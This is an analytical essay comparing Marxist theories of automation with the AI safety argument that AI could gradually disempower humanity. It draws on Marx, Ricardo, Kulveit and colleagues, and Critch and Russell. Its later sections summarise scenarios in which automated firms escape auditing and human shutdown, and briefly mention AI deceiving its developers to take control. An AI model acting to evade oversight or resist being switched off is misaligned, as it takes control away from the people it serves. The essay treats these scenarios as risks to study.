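# Marxist and Labor-Process Theories of Automation Compared with the AI Disempowerment Argument

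## The two arguments and what would make them the same

Marxist theories of automation explain how employers use machinery to get more out of their workers and to make each worker easier to replace. Karl Marx developed the original version in the 1850s and 1860s, and later theorists of the workplace extended it to offices, warehouses and software. The AI disempowerment argument comes from AI safety, a field that studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Since 2024, writers in that field have argued that once AI can replace human work generally, people will lose the influence over economies and states that they had because others needed them. Both arguments tie power to work, but people on the left and in AI safety disagree about whether the newer one extends the older class analysis or is a different thesis. The answer matters in practice because strikes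 work against employers who still need workers, but may be useless if AI can replace those workers entirely.

### A bank, a voice bot and 45 jobs

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying that a new AI "voice bot" had reduced calls. The Finance Sector Union told its members in a notice, *WIN*, that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. A spokesperson conceded that the bank had misjudged which roles it needed, Information Age reported in *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*.

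A Marxist sees owners gaining over workers here. The bank wants to spend less on wages for answering calls, and the 2,400 people in its contact centers now know that a bot might replace them. That knowledge strengthens the bank's position in the next pay negotiation, even if the bot never works well. A disempowerment theorist asks what happens when a later version can handle the calls and other systems can approve the loans, write the code and run the branches. On that view, cutting the 45 jobs is a first step toward an economy that can run without people, including the bank's directors.

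The ending complicates both readings, because the bank still needed people on the phones and the staff had a union that could take it to a tribunal. Sociologists of labor distinguish structural power, which workers have when they are scarce or can stop production, from associational power, which comes from unions and parties. The 45 workers had some of both, and it is hard to say which changed the bank's decision.

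Bigger cuts have followed elsewhere. Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) covers layoffs at a rival bank, which the union puts at 6% of the workforce. In November 2026 a parliamentary inquiry summoned the heads of Australia's four largest banks over what The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) describes as thousands of lost jobs. A bank that moves its calls abroad still needs people to answer them, so the offshoring fits the Marxist account but does not support the AI disempowerment argument. Most employers have also not gone far with AI yet. Gibson's *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 21% of 275 service leaders said they had cut human agents because of AI, by 16.7% on average. If the firms were of similar size, that would be about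 3.5% of all their agents.

### The economic terms

Labor is work done for pay, and by extension the people who do it. Capital, in ordinary economics, is the stock of things used to produce other things, such as buildings, machines and software. Marxists also use the word for a relation between people. *Why We Fear AI* (Blix and Glimmer, 2025) describes this as a relation in which some people own assets that bring in more assets, and the rest make a living by working for the owners.

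Bargaining power is the ability to get good terms from a deal, and it depends on what each side can do without the other. Suppose a call center agent's work brings in *v* for the employer, the employer could get the same work done another way for *r*, and the agent could earn *b* elsewhere. The wage must then lie between *b* and the lower of *v* and *r*. *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at 2 to 10 dollars with a human and at pennies with AI. If software takes a call for 20 cents and an agent takes eight calls an hour, the employer has no reason to pay the agent more than $1.60 an hour for that work, however skilled the agent is, so the agent's protection is the option of earning *b* elsewhere.

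Automating one task lowers *r* in one trade and leaves most other trades alone. But if machines could do every job more cheaply than people, *r* would fall everywhere, and *b* would fall with it, because *b* is the wage in some other job. Economists disagree about how far *b* would fall. Neely (2026), in *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task*, reports that the same bank has since broken every role into its component tasks to show staff which adjacent roles they could move into. Neely, a consultant, argues that AI automates tasks and hardly ever a whole job. That fairly describes how firms manage the change now, but the bank's plan works only while there are adjacent roles.

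The labor share is the part of national income that is paid for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the labor share near 60%. This share can fall while wages rise. If national income doubles from 100 to 200 and total wages rise from 60 to 80, workers earn a third more, but their share falls from 60% to 40%. A group can therefore lose power relative to another group without getting poorer.

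AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition. Blix and Glimmer quote the one most relevant to this subject, from the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The word "most" allows for some work at which these systems would not outperform humans, and much depends on how much of that work there would be and how well it would pay.

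### The premises

The older argument, in outline:

1. A small class owns the means of production, and most people live by selling their labor power, their capacity to work, for a wage.
2. Owners profit because workers create more value than they get back in wages. Marx called the difference surplus value.
3. Competition drives owners to bring in machines, which cheapen goods and enlarge that surplus.
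4. Machines take over the skill in a job, so that a cheaper worker, an unemployed one or another machine can replace the person who had it.
5. Workers lose bargaining power to owners, who still need workers as a class, since surplus value comes from their labor.

The newer argument, condensed mainly from Kulveit and colleagues, runs as follows:

1. People influence firms and states explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because those institutions cannot run without human work and thought.
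2. AI will become able to do nearly all of that work as well as people do, and more cheaply.
3. Firms and states that hold back will lose ground to those that do not, so replacement goes ahead even where few people want it.
4. Institutions that no longer depend on people have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases lose force too.
5. Humanity as a whole ends up unable to command resources or steer events, perhaps permanently.

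Marx made the older case most fully in *Capital Volume One*, where he argues that machinery shortens the part of the day in which workers earn their own keep and lengthens the part in which they work unpaid for the owner. Labor-process theorists study how managers organize and control work, and *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026), a review of their field, traces how workers lost bargaining power when they could no longer monopolize expertise. Post-work writers welcome automation as a way out of wage labor. They draw on a passage in which Marx imagines labor ceasing to be "the great well-spring of wealth", excerpted in For Work / Against Work's *Fragment on Machines*. AI safety researchers make the newer case in different ways. Kulveit and colleagues describe human influence eroding step by step, without any AI seizing power, while Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments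 and companies that get their income from AI will stop investing in their people, as some oil states have.

In both lists, competition drives replacement, and people who are easy to replace have little leverage. The lists differ because Marx's owners continue to need workers, while the institutions in the AI safety writers' argument eventually stop needing them. The two conclusions therefore cannot both be true of one economy at the same time. They could be true of the same economy at different times, which is roughly what "carried further" would have to mean.

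### Five tests

If the AI argument is class analysis carried further, the two should match, except in scale, on five points: who loses, why the losers had power before, what drives replacement, whether the loss can be reversed, and who could act against it.

In Marxist accounts of automation, workers lose and owners gain. AI safety writers disagree about who wins and who loses. Drago and Laine's winners are powerful actors such as states and companies, much like the winners in older socialist accounts. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on the disempowerment argument, goes much further. It argues that even if developers succeed in making AI do what its users want, people will hand over more and more power until AIs control the future and a growing share of its resources. In that outcome owners lose too, and no class of humans wins.

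The two arguments are most alike in how they explain why people had power before. In *The Economic Doctrines of Karl Marx*, Karl Kautsky explained why craft workers in early workshops kept some independence from their employer. Such a worker "cannot be replaced overnight", the business could not continue without the work, and the workers knew this and tried to keep it that way. Kulveit and colleagues extend that reasoning from one trade to all of humanity. But Kautsky's workers had an advantage over other workers who were easier to replace, and it is not obvious that humanity as a group has ever held, or used, a comparable advantage.

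Both accounts say that cost and competition drive replacement, but Marxists add a motive. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* asks whom "labor-saving" machinery saves labor for, and gives as one example Amazon's use of algorithms against workers trying to organize. Pasquinelli (2026), in *Vectors for Workers*, argues that a theory of automation should explain why machinery takes one form and not another, whereas much writing on AI asks only about its impact. AI safety writers mostly assume the technology is coming and ask how competition will affect its use. This difference is limited, though, because Marxists also explain behavior by competition. *Why We Fear AI* argues that an oil executive is not free to want less profit because of markets and stock prices, and Kulveit and colleagues could adopt that passage nearly unchanged.

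The call-center case is most useful for testing whether workers' losses can be reversed. The 45 jobs came back, and Information Age notes that the payments firm Klarna and the technology company IBM also rehired staff after replacing them with AI. Workers have often lost leverage in one trade and found it in another. AI safety writers expect no such recovery once machines can do the new trades as well. *Extinction-level capitalism* takes a position in between, arguing that AI need only amplify the existing concentration of capital to erode democracy, possibly beyond repair. If so, a loss could become permanent while many people still had jobs.

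On the remaining question of who could act, Marxists answer that workers can, because production stops when they stop working. If AI does the work, a strike no longer stops production, so governments, voters and AI companies would have to act, preferably while workers still have some leverage to help them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, expects people to keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, which makes the remedy political. But a legal right to vote doesn't settle the disagreement, which is over whether votes still bind a government that could get its revenue, administration and soldiers without the voters.

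### Old wine or a new thesis

There is a serious case that the two arguments are the same one renamed. Blix and Glimmer draw on the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's remark that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". They argue that a longshoreman and a billionaire may both dread AI, but the billionaire will likely be among those who use it and the longshoreman among those it is used against. Talk of a threat to "humanity" hides this difference. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used class terms, saying that "the balance of power between capital and labor could easily get messed up" (quoted in the International Socialist Organisation's *Artificial Intelligence as Class Struggle*). If those who own the machines decide whom the machines displace, a Marxist can fairly ask what the vocabulary of disempowerment adds.

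Some doubts come from the left. Villarreal (2025), in *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo*, finds merit in Blix and Glimmer's book but complains that its reliance on well-worn academic theory shuts out a broader discussion of AI. Marx's economics pose a more damaging problem. Larry Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, reads Marx as holding that mass technological unemployment could not happen within capitalism. The economist Branko Milanovic (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, gives a reason: if profit comes from living labor, an economy that employs none yields no profit, and capitalists stop investing. Marx's theory would then rule out a rich, fully automated economy with idle masses, so predicting one contradicts the theory rather than extending it. A Marxist can reply that the analysis of class and control survives without the theory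 of value, but many Marxists would not give that theory up.

Whether the two arguments are the same depends on which version of each is being compared. Drago and Laine's account, which has identifiable winners, is much closer to class analysis than one in which AIs hold the resources and their former owners have nothing.

### What the evidence can settle

Close reading can establish what Marx and the AI safety writers claimed, including whether Marx thought owners could ever do without workers, but not whether either was right. Economic models can show whether an economy without wage earners is coherent, given assumptions about who owns the machines and who buys the output. Workplace studies are the best source on what managers do with machinery, but none has been done in an economy that needed no workers. Statistics on wages and the labor share have the same limit, since they measure automation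 that left workers other jobs to go to. Historical comparison comes closer to the situation in the AI argument, because some states have lived off oil and had little need of their people's work, though they still needed people to guard the wells. People have often predicted the end of work too early. That is a reason to distrust confident dates, and a weaker reason to think that a machine able to do any job would have the same effects as machines that could do only a few.

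## Marx's texts on machinery and the need for workers

Marx's most relevant writings on machinery for this comparison are his private notebooks of 1857 and 1858, now known as the *Grundrisse*, and the first volume of *Capital*, published in 1867. In the notebooks, he forecasts that capitalist production will break down as machines take over the work. In *Capital*, he makes no such forecast and describes an economy that repeatedly throws people out of work and takes them back. How close Marx seems to the AI disempowerment argument depends a good deal on which text a reader has in mind.

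### The working day

On Marx's account, an employer who buys a day's labor power pays roughly what it costs to keep a worker fed, housed and fit to return the next morning. The worker can produce more than that in a day. Liu gives the example of a worker who adds $10 of value and receives $4 in wages, which leaves $6 of surplus value for the employer. If the day lasts ten hours, the worker adds value equal to the wage in the first four (necessary labor) and works the other six unpaid (surplus labor). Nobody has cheated, because the employer paid the going price for labor power.

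Machines do not add value in this way. In Liu's example, a machine that costs $100 and makes 1,000 units before it wears out passes on only ten cents of value to each unit. Marx concluded that only living workers produce surplus value. Most economists today reject that conclusion, since a machine can also earn its owner more than it cost, but much of what Marx says about the need for workers depends on it.

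Marx calls the surplus an employer gains by lengthening the working day, here from ten hours to eleven, absolute surplus value. Relative surplus value comes from shortening the necessary part of the day. If the food and clothes a worker lives on take half as much labor to produce, the same standard of living costs $2 instead of $4, necessary labor falls from four hours to two, and surplus labor rises from six hours to eight. The worker's hours and standard of living stay the same, but the worker's share of the new value falls from two fifths to one fifth.

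No single employer can make labor power cheaper by installing machines, because one mill's output hardly changes the cost of living. Employers install them because of competition, which Marx says in *Capital* is "fought by cheapening of commodities". Suppose every shirt takes an hour of labor and sells for $1, ignoring materials and the cost of machines. One shirtmaker installs a machine that halves the time. At 80 cents a shirt, this firm undercuts its competitors and still takes in $1.60 for an hour's work. The others copy it or close, the price falls toward 50 cents, and the extra profit disappears. Shirts stay cheap, though, which slightly lowers the cost of living, so employers everywhere can pay slightly less for labor power.

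Low wages slow this process down. An employer compares a machine's cost with the wages it saves, which are less than the value the work adds, as Heinrich (2013) points out in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, a study of how Marx's thinking changed between the notebooks and *Capital*. In the example above, an hour of labor costs the employer 40 cents. A machine that saved an hour per shirt but added 60 cents to the shirt's cost would save society labor, but the employer would still refuse it. Full automation under Marx's rules would therefore require machines that cost less than even very badly paid workers.

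### A competitor and a weapon

Under what Marx called formal subsumption, people work for capital but keep their old methods, as when an employer gathers hand weavers under one roof. Real subsumption begins when the employer reorganizes the work itself, above all around machinery. In the chapter on machinery, Marx describes how the tool and the skill of handling it both pass to the machine, which then sets the worker's pace. Because the workers no longer supply the motion, a mill can replace one operative with another without stopping. Manufacturers did this on a large scale between 1848 and 1850, when they ran relays of workers in their revolt against limits on working hours. Marx also quotes a statement in which masters told operatives that a common laborer could learn their skill with six months' training. Craft workers, whom Kautsky described as hard to replace overnight, had lost that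 protection.

Marx writes that when a machine takes over a trade completely, it competes with the workers, who become "unsaleable, like paper money thrown out of currency". His main example is the English hand-loom weavers. Their trade died out over several decades, and many of their families lived on 2½ pence a day. This passage comes closer to the AI disempowerment argument than anything else in *Capital* if one imagines the same thing happening in every trade at once, but Marx doesn't imagine that. His displaced workers still find work, by crowding into whatever other trades will take them, and they drag wages there below the value of labor power.

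Marx writes that one could write a history of inventions made since 1830 solely to give capital weapons against workers' revolts. His best evidence is the testimony of James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, to an official commission on trade unions. Nasmyth said that after the engineers' strikes of 1851 he brought in self-acting machine tools that a boy could mind and cut the number of grown men from 1,500 to 750, and that his profits rose considerably. Andrew Ure, a champion of the factory system, wrote that the self-acting mule, a spinning machine, would "restore order among the industrious classes".

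Such testimony is hard to dismiss because it comes from the employers' side. But Ure was promoting the factory and had reason to exaggerate, and Marx points out that Ure claims both that strikes speed up mechanization and that they slow it down. Nasmyth's tools also saved money, so "solely" is too strong for that case. The chapter's statistics need similar care. Between 1861 and 1868, British cotton mills shed 50,505 workers while adding about 1.6 million spindles, and Marx attributes the job losses to improvements in machinery spurred by the American Civil War. But his table also shows that the mills had added about 72,000 workers in the previous four years, so employment was still higher in 1868 than in 1857.

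### Idle workers who stay useful

Marx disputes the view, held by many economists of his time, that machinery always frees enough capital to re-employ the workers it displaces. He gives the example of a carpet factory whose owner spends £3,000 a year on raw material and £3,000 on wages for 100 workers. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends their £1,500 in wages on a machine. This frees no capital, because he still spends £6,000 but now employs only 50 people. If the machine had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 could have hired at most about 16 workers. Machine makers gain some work, but the £1,500 must also cover their materials and their employer's profit, and the machine doesn't need replacing until it wears out. Meanwhile, the dismissed carpet makers stop buying £1,500 worth of food and other goods, which causes job losses in those trades too.

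Marx does not conclude that machinery must reduce employment. Cheaper cloth sells in larger quantities, and if power looms turn out four times as much of it, somebody has to produce four times as much raw material. The chapter on accumulation in *Capital* illustrates the general pattern with an example in which total capital triples from £6,000 to £18,000 while the share spent on wages falls from 50% to 20%. Spending on wages, and with it the demand for labor, rises by a fifth, from £3,000 to £3,600. Marx argued that the number of people looking for work grows faster than this demand, creating a surplus he called the industrial reserve army.

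Marx argues in *Capital* that the unemployed help employers by holding down the demands of people who have jobs and by being available when business picks up. He quotes Herman Merivale, a former Oxford economist, who warned that if Britain shipped several hundred thousand surplus workers abroad during a slump, manufacturers would run short of labor as soon as demand returned, and replacing the adults would take a generation. New industries such as railways also needed to hire large numbers of workers quickly without depleting older trades. Marx therefore calls the surplus population "a condition of existence of the capitalist mode of production".

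Marx argues that when employed people work longer hours, fewer others find jobs, and competition from the unemployed forces the employed to accept the longer hours. He says that if England cut hours to a reasonable level, it would not have enough workers to keep production at its existing scale. He also describes farm wages in Wiltshire, which rose from 7 to 8 shillings a week in the 1850s as war, railways and mines drew people off the land. Farmers brought in more machinery and soon had spare laborers again. One decade in a few farming counties is weak evidence for a general law of wages, and Marx's further claim that the reserve army brings growing misery has long been disputed.

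Marx uses "surplus" in a relative sense, to mean more people than capital needs on average for its growth, and their number shrinks in every boom. Unemployed spinners can put pressure on employed ones, and hope to be rehired in an upturn, only while mills still employ spinners. The reserve army is therefore not yet the unneeded population of the AI disempowerment argument, though the difference may matter little to someone who has been out of work for ten years.

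### The Fragment on Machines

Marx goes further in the notebook pages that editors have titled *The Fragment on Machines*. He describes an automatic system of machinery in which the worker no longer makes the product but stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator". Output comes to depend less on hours worked than on science and its application. Marx calls machines "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand", and says their spread shows how far the "general intellect" has come to control the conditions of social life. He wrote that term in English and used it only once.

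Marx then argues that capital reduces labor time to a minimum while keeping it as the measure of wealth. Once direct labor is no longer the main source of wealth, its duration can no longer measure wealth, and "production based on exchange value breaks down". Marx welcomes this because the time saved could go to everyone's own development, and post-work writers have emphasized the passage.

The Fragment is less of a forecast of full automation than its reputation suggests. In it, direct labor becomes "indispensable but subordinate", and wealth becomes only "relatively" independent of labor time. Marx adds that machinery is introduced only where workers are available in masses, to cut their number to what the process requires. The breakdown also depends on people acting, since he says a few pages later that the mass of workers must themselves appropriate their surplus labor. Marx's watchman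 is a person, whereas AI safety writers expect machines to take over the watching as well.

### Whether Marx dropped the idea

Heinrich thinks the breakdown argument is a mistake that Marx later corrected. The argument is that machines push direct labor out of production, so labor stops being the great source of wealth, labor time stops measuring wealth, and capitalism therefore collapses. Heinrich objects to each step. Mechanization has a limit, because employers refuse machines that cost more than the wages they save. If "wealth" means useful things, labor was never their only great source, since nature contributes too. If it means value, it depends on all the labor society normally needs to make a good, including the labor that went into the machines. A coat that used to take nine hours of tailoring and one hour's worth of machinery may now take one hour of each. Its value has dropped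 from ten hours to two, but labor time still measures it. Even if measuring became difficult, it is unclear why production should collapse.

On this account, Marx in 1858 did not yet clearly distinguish concrete labor, such as spinning or baking, from abstract labor, the general human effort that exchange compares. He also had only a rudimentary idea of relative surplus value. By 1867 he had worked out both, and he reduced the great contradiction to a riddle taken from the eighteenth-century French economist François Quesnay: why do capitalists, who care only about exchange value, keep lowering the exchange value of their goods? They do it because they want the surplus value in the goods, and cheapening goods increases it. Machinery then looks like capitalism's normal way of making profits. Heinrich also gives a biographical reason for the change. Marx wrote the notebooks during the world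 economic crisis of 1857, when he expected revolution and feared that his book would come too late. The crisis soon passed, and capitalism came out of it stronger.

Moishe Postone, a Canadian historian who taught at the University of Chicago, read the same pages very differently in *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993). He argued that the Fragment agrees with *Capital* that labor time remains the measure of value as long as capitalism lasts, even as it becomes an ever poorer guide to what society could produce. He took the passage to describe this widening gap, which people could close by abolishing value, and not to predict that capitalism would collapse automatically.

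Italian Marxists put these pages of the *Grundrisse* to their own use. Raniero Panzieri published them in 1964 in the journal of *operaismo* (workerism), a current that treated workers' struggles as the cause of capitalist development rather than a reaction to it. Antonio Negri lectured on them in Paris in 1978 and wanted the *Grundrisse* read "for itself", which Heinrich regards as a way of avoiding Marx's later self-correction. In 1990 Paolo Virno argued that the general intellect exists not only in machines but also, as Pasquinelli quotes him, in the forms of knowledge that structure communication and drive "mass intellectual labour". If Virno is right, automation leaves educated workers with knowledge that capital needs and cannot easily take away.

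Pasquinelli (2019), in *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, doubts that knowledge will stay with living people, because AI has shown that firms can measure and automate it much as they did manual work. That is a serious problem for Virno's version, which depends on knowledge staying with them. Pasquinelli also traces the phrase "general intellect" to William Thompson, a utopian socialist who used it in 1824 and warned that knowledge could become an instrument "detached from labour and opposed to it". Marx cites Thompson's book in *Capital*, so he knew the book, but he could have met the phrase elsewhere, since *The London Magazine* was using it by 1828. According to Pasquinelli, Marx replaces the general intellect in *Capital* with the "collective worker", meaning the whole cooperating workforce, and gives up the prediction of collapse.

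In *Marx against Marx* (2019), Spence also finds that the Fragment doesn't fit with the rest of Marx's thought, and argues that its main theme is fixed capital (machinery and buildings) rather than the general intellect. The evidence favors Heinrich and Pasquinelli on what Marx came to believe, because in 1867 he treated the same subject in a book he had prepared for print and left out the breakdown. This omission does not show that the breakdown could never happen. Heinrich's reply works only if some labor remains, at least in the workshops that build the machines.

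### Ricardo's redundant population

Before Marx, David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the previous generation, had also taken the workers' side on machinery. He had at first believed that labor-saving machines benefited everyone, but in 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition of his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, to say that he had been wrong. In it he imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which replaces the wages and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After he spends his usual £2,000 on himself, £5,500 remains for next year's wages, so he can employ less than half as many people, although his capital is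 still worth £20,000.

Ricardo then argues that if profit stays at £2,000, it makes no difference to the capitalist whether the total product is worth £3,000 or £15,000. But the workers live off the total, and when it shrinks, part of the population becomes "redundant". Ricardo concludes that workers who think machinery often harms them are not prejudiced or mistaken. In his second example, a farmer feeds horses with the food that used to support fifty men.

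Ricardo and Marx are closer on technological unemployment than Liu suggests. Liu writes that Ricardo thought it very likely, while Marx thought high levels of it unlikely under capitalism. Nothing in Ricardo's example forces the capitalist to hire again, so the unemployment can last. But Ricardo says that he supposed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, that real inventions come gradually, and that savings out of cheaper goods should soon restore the demand for labor. He also warns against discouraging machinery, since capital would then go abroad and employ nobody at home. Marx expected that there would always be a surplus population and that it would grow. He lists the economist Nassau Senior among the believers in automatic re-employment, but Senior's *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) had allowed that machinery could lower wages in two cases, one of them taken from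 Ricardo.

Ricardo is closer than Marx to the AI safety writers in one respect, because he describes a capitalist who can employ fewer people without losing any income and so has no reason to mind.

### Living labor and the power to organize

Ricardo remarks in passing that machinery "cannot be worked without the assistance of men". If a better machine made that false, the rest of his chapter could still hold, but Marx's theory would be harder to sustain. Twenty workers who each give six surplus hours a day produce 120 hours of surplus labor. Ten workers on the same ten-hour day cannot match that, even if they live on nothing, because they work only 100 hours. An owner can extract more surplus labor from each worker for a while, but without workers there is no surplus value, and Marx's theory of a falling rate of profit starts from this difficulty. In *Capital* he therefore treats the need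 for living labor as part of what capital is.

Marx also assumed that workers would work together. Factory work took away individual skill and imposed what he calls "barrack discipline", but it also put hundreds of people in one building under the same rules. Near the end of the first volume of *Capital*, he describes a working class that capitalist production itself disciplines, unites and organizes. An employer could train a replacement for any one operative in six months, but could not easily replace all of them at once unless enough unemployed people were available. This is why Marx emphasizes unions that bring the employed and the unemployed together, and why, he says, employers and economists denounced such unions for breaking the "sacred" law of supply and demand. The same employers willingly broke that law in the colonies, where they had no reserve army of unemployed workers and called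 on the state to use force.

This power depends on many workers being able to stop production together, not on any worker being scarce. They can do this only while production needs many workers. In 1858, Marx came close to describing a factory that needed hardly any workers. He wrote that the mass of workers must take over their own surplus labor, but he did not explain how they could do this once most of them no longer worked in the factory.

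## The AI disempowerment argument and the evidence it cites

The AI disempowerment argument starts from an economy much like the nearly empty factory in Marx's notebooks, but Kulveit and colleagues, its main proponents, did not get the idea from Marx. Their January 2025 paper, *Gradual Disempowerment*, cites neither Marx nor labor-process theory. It relies on the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz for the claim that AI could replace workers generally, and on Nicholas Kaldor for the long stability of the labor share. Its account of why rulers came to depend on their subjects' cooperation draws on the historian Charles Tilly and the political scientist Margaret Levi. The source closest to a critique of capitalism is a 2021 paper by Leggett, which describes corporations as machines that "enforce a singleness of purpose". The two traditions developed separately, though they could still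 have arrived at the same idea.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues first claim that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees that they will. They call this alignment, the word AI researchers use when a system does what people want. As evidence, they cite governments that seized property and revoked rights within a few years. These cases amply show that alignment isn't guaranteed, but a Marxist would dispute that economies mostly produce what people want, since on Marx's account the economy serves owners. Kulveit and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not mean existing institutions are just or satisfy everyone, which narrows the disagreement but does not remove it.

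Their second claim is that people keep institutions aligned implicitly as well as through explicit acts such as voting, buying, striking and boycotting. Implicit influence requires no intention. Shops reliably have coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and buyers have money from doing other useful work. States have likewise needed taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people in the security forces, and they can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence may matter more than explicit influence, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it absent.

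For states, the evidence is again historical. Tilly argued that rulers became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes and military service. South Korea and Taiwan, on this account, invested in education as autocracies and became democracies two generations later. Such cases show that states have often treated people well when they needed them, but other causes could explain both the need and the treatment. The title of one article on schooling that Kulveit and colleagues cite, by Agustina Paglayan, includes "the violent origins of public school systems", which suggests that some governments built schools because they feared unrest rather than because they needed skilled workers. Also, if the implicit mechanism has always been present, nobody has observed what happens without it.

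### What AI would change

The third claim is that people lose both kinds of influence as AI takes over their work. A company that decent people refuse to work for can use AI instead. As consumers' share of income falls, their spending has less influence on what gets made. Strikers lose leverage because the employer has an alternative to their labor. Marx spent much of a chapter on this last point, which Kulveit and colleagues cover in half a sentence.

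The argument depends on AI being a general substitute for people. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left workers free to move to others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do, and AI may come to do both. Kulveit and colleagues reproduce a simplified version of a simulation by Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The simulation assumes that the share of tasks only people can do falls to zero within a fixed time. The fall in wages follows from this assumption, which is an extrapolation from recent progress in AI.

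Competition is supposed to keep the process going. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of more computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages and social security contributions apply to people but not to software. Expectations can also push firms towards AI. If students think AI will do a certain job by the time they qualify, fewer of them train for it, and employers who can't find staff have another reason to buy the AI. This could happen even if the forecast was wrong. Marx's shirtmakers copied their competitor's machine for much the same reason that these firms adopt AI, and the economic case for adoption is sound. The paper offers less support for the claim that competition also makes firms give up supervising the AI.

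The fourth claim is that AI will act on bad incentives more effectively than people do. Its example is social media, where companies have already used algorithms to make content more addictive. A business that profits from such content would profit more with a system that tests thousands of variations a day. This extrapolation is reasonable, although regulators could use similar systems to detect the practice.

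### Economy, culture and state together

Kulveit and colleagues base their account of culture mainly on the work of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study how beliefs and practices spread and compete somewhat as species do. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit goes away once AI systems can create ideas and pass them on to one another. Their example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. They say that the harm was small. Because the spread depended on people posting the conversations, the case illustrates a pattern that machines can preserve but falls well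 short of a culture that continues without people.

The fifth claim is that problems in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse. The tobacco industry used its profits to influence both laws and attitudes, and AI companies have similar reasons to lobby against regulation. Trying to fix a problem in one area can also create one in another. If people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, the state gains more control over what they read. Redistributing income through the state could also give it more control over people.

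Influence between institutions can also do good, as when a healthy democracy regulates a harmful industry. Kulveit and colleagues expect the harmful influence to dominate because all three systems stop depending on people at about the same time. Their fifth claim therefore depends on the third and would fail if the third did.

The disempowerment argument does not require any AI to seek power. Companies want profits, governments want to keep up with their rivals, and some people want society to accept their romance with a chatbot, so each gives AI a little more influence. Most earlier writing on AI risk instead describes people misusing AI, or an AI system with the wrong goals deceiving its developers and taking control.

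### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The sixth and last claim is that people end up disempowered, and Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, living on investments or government payments, while their share of economic influence shrinks toward zero. They still vote, but politicians ask AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within the states around them. Marx describes a similar relative decline, in which workers' share of new value can fall without any drop in their living standards. Those workers still produce the employer's surplus, though, which people in the AI scenario would not.

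In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Suppose a household with an income of 100 spends 30 on food, energy and housing. Its income then triples to 300, but AI companies bid so much for land and electricity that the same food, energy and housing cost eleven times as much. The household can't afford the 330 it now needs for them, even though entertainment and medical advice may be almost free.

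Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, because growth and living standards would both look good. The risk of extinction comes from absolute disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues give little support for the step from relative to absolute disempowerment. They describe several ways it could happen, including competition for land and neglect of the supply chains people depend on, but do not estimate how likely these are. They also propose ways to track the process, such as measuring AI's share of national income separately from those of labor and capital.

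### The production web

Critch and Russell (2023) had already told a story with a similar ending in *TASRA*, their classification of large-scale risks from AI. Companies buy software that helps managers, and it soon does the managers' jobs. Another version of the software replaces the engineers. Most people who lose their jobs get generous severance pay, and goods become cheaper, so the average quality of life improves in almost every country. Companies that insist on keeping people close because they can't match the lower prices.

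Automated companies then start to prefer trading with one another, because deals go faster without a human on the other side. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight, together with robotic factories, can eventually supply everything they need among themselves. Critch and Russell call this a production web. Its companies need no outside workers, suppliers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to look after people. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them too heavily to switch them off easily.

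The production web story is fiction, and Critch and Russell support it with analogies. Algal blooms feed on sunlight and seawater without any human involvement and sometimes poison swimmers. Some human colonies have grown independent enough to revolt. Some ants that live on acacia trees lose the ability to digest food from other sources. The oil industry, which people built and now find hard to regulate, is the most relevant comparison, but oil companies lobby through human employees and sell to human customers. In the flash crash of 2010, interacting trading algorithms wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes before people stepped in and reversed the damage. These cases help readers imagine a production web, but they don't show that one is likely.

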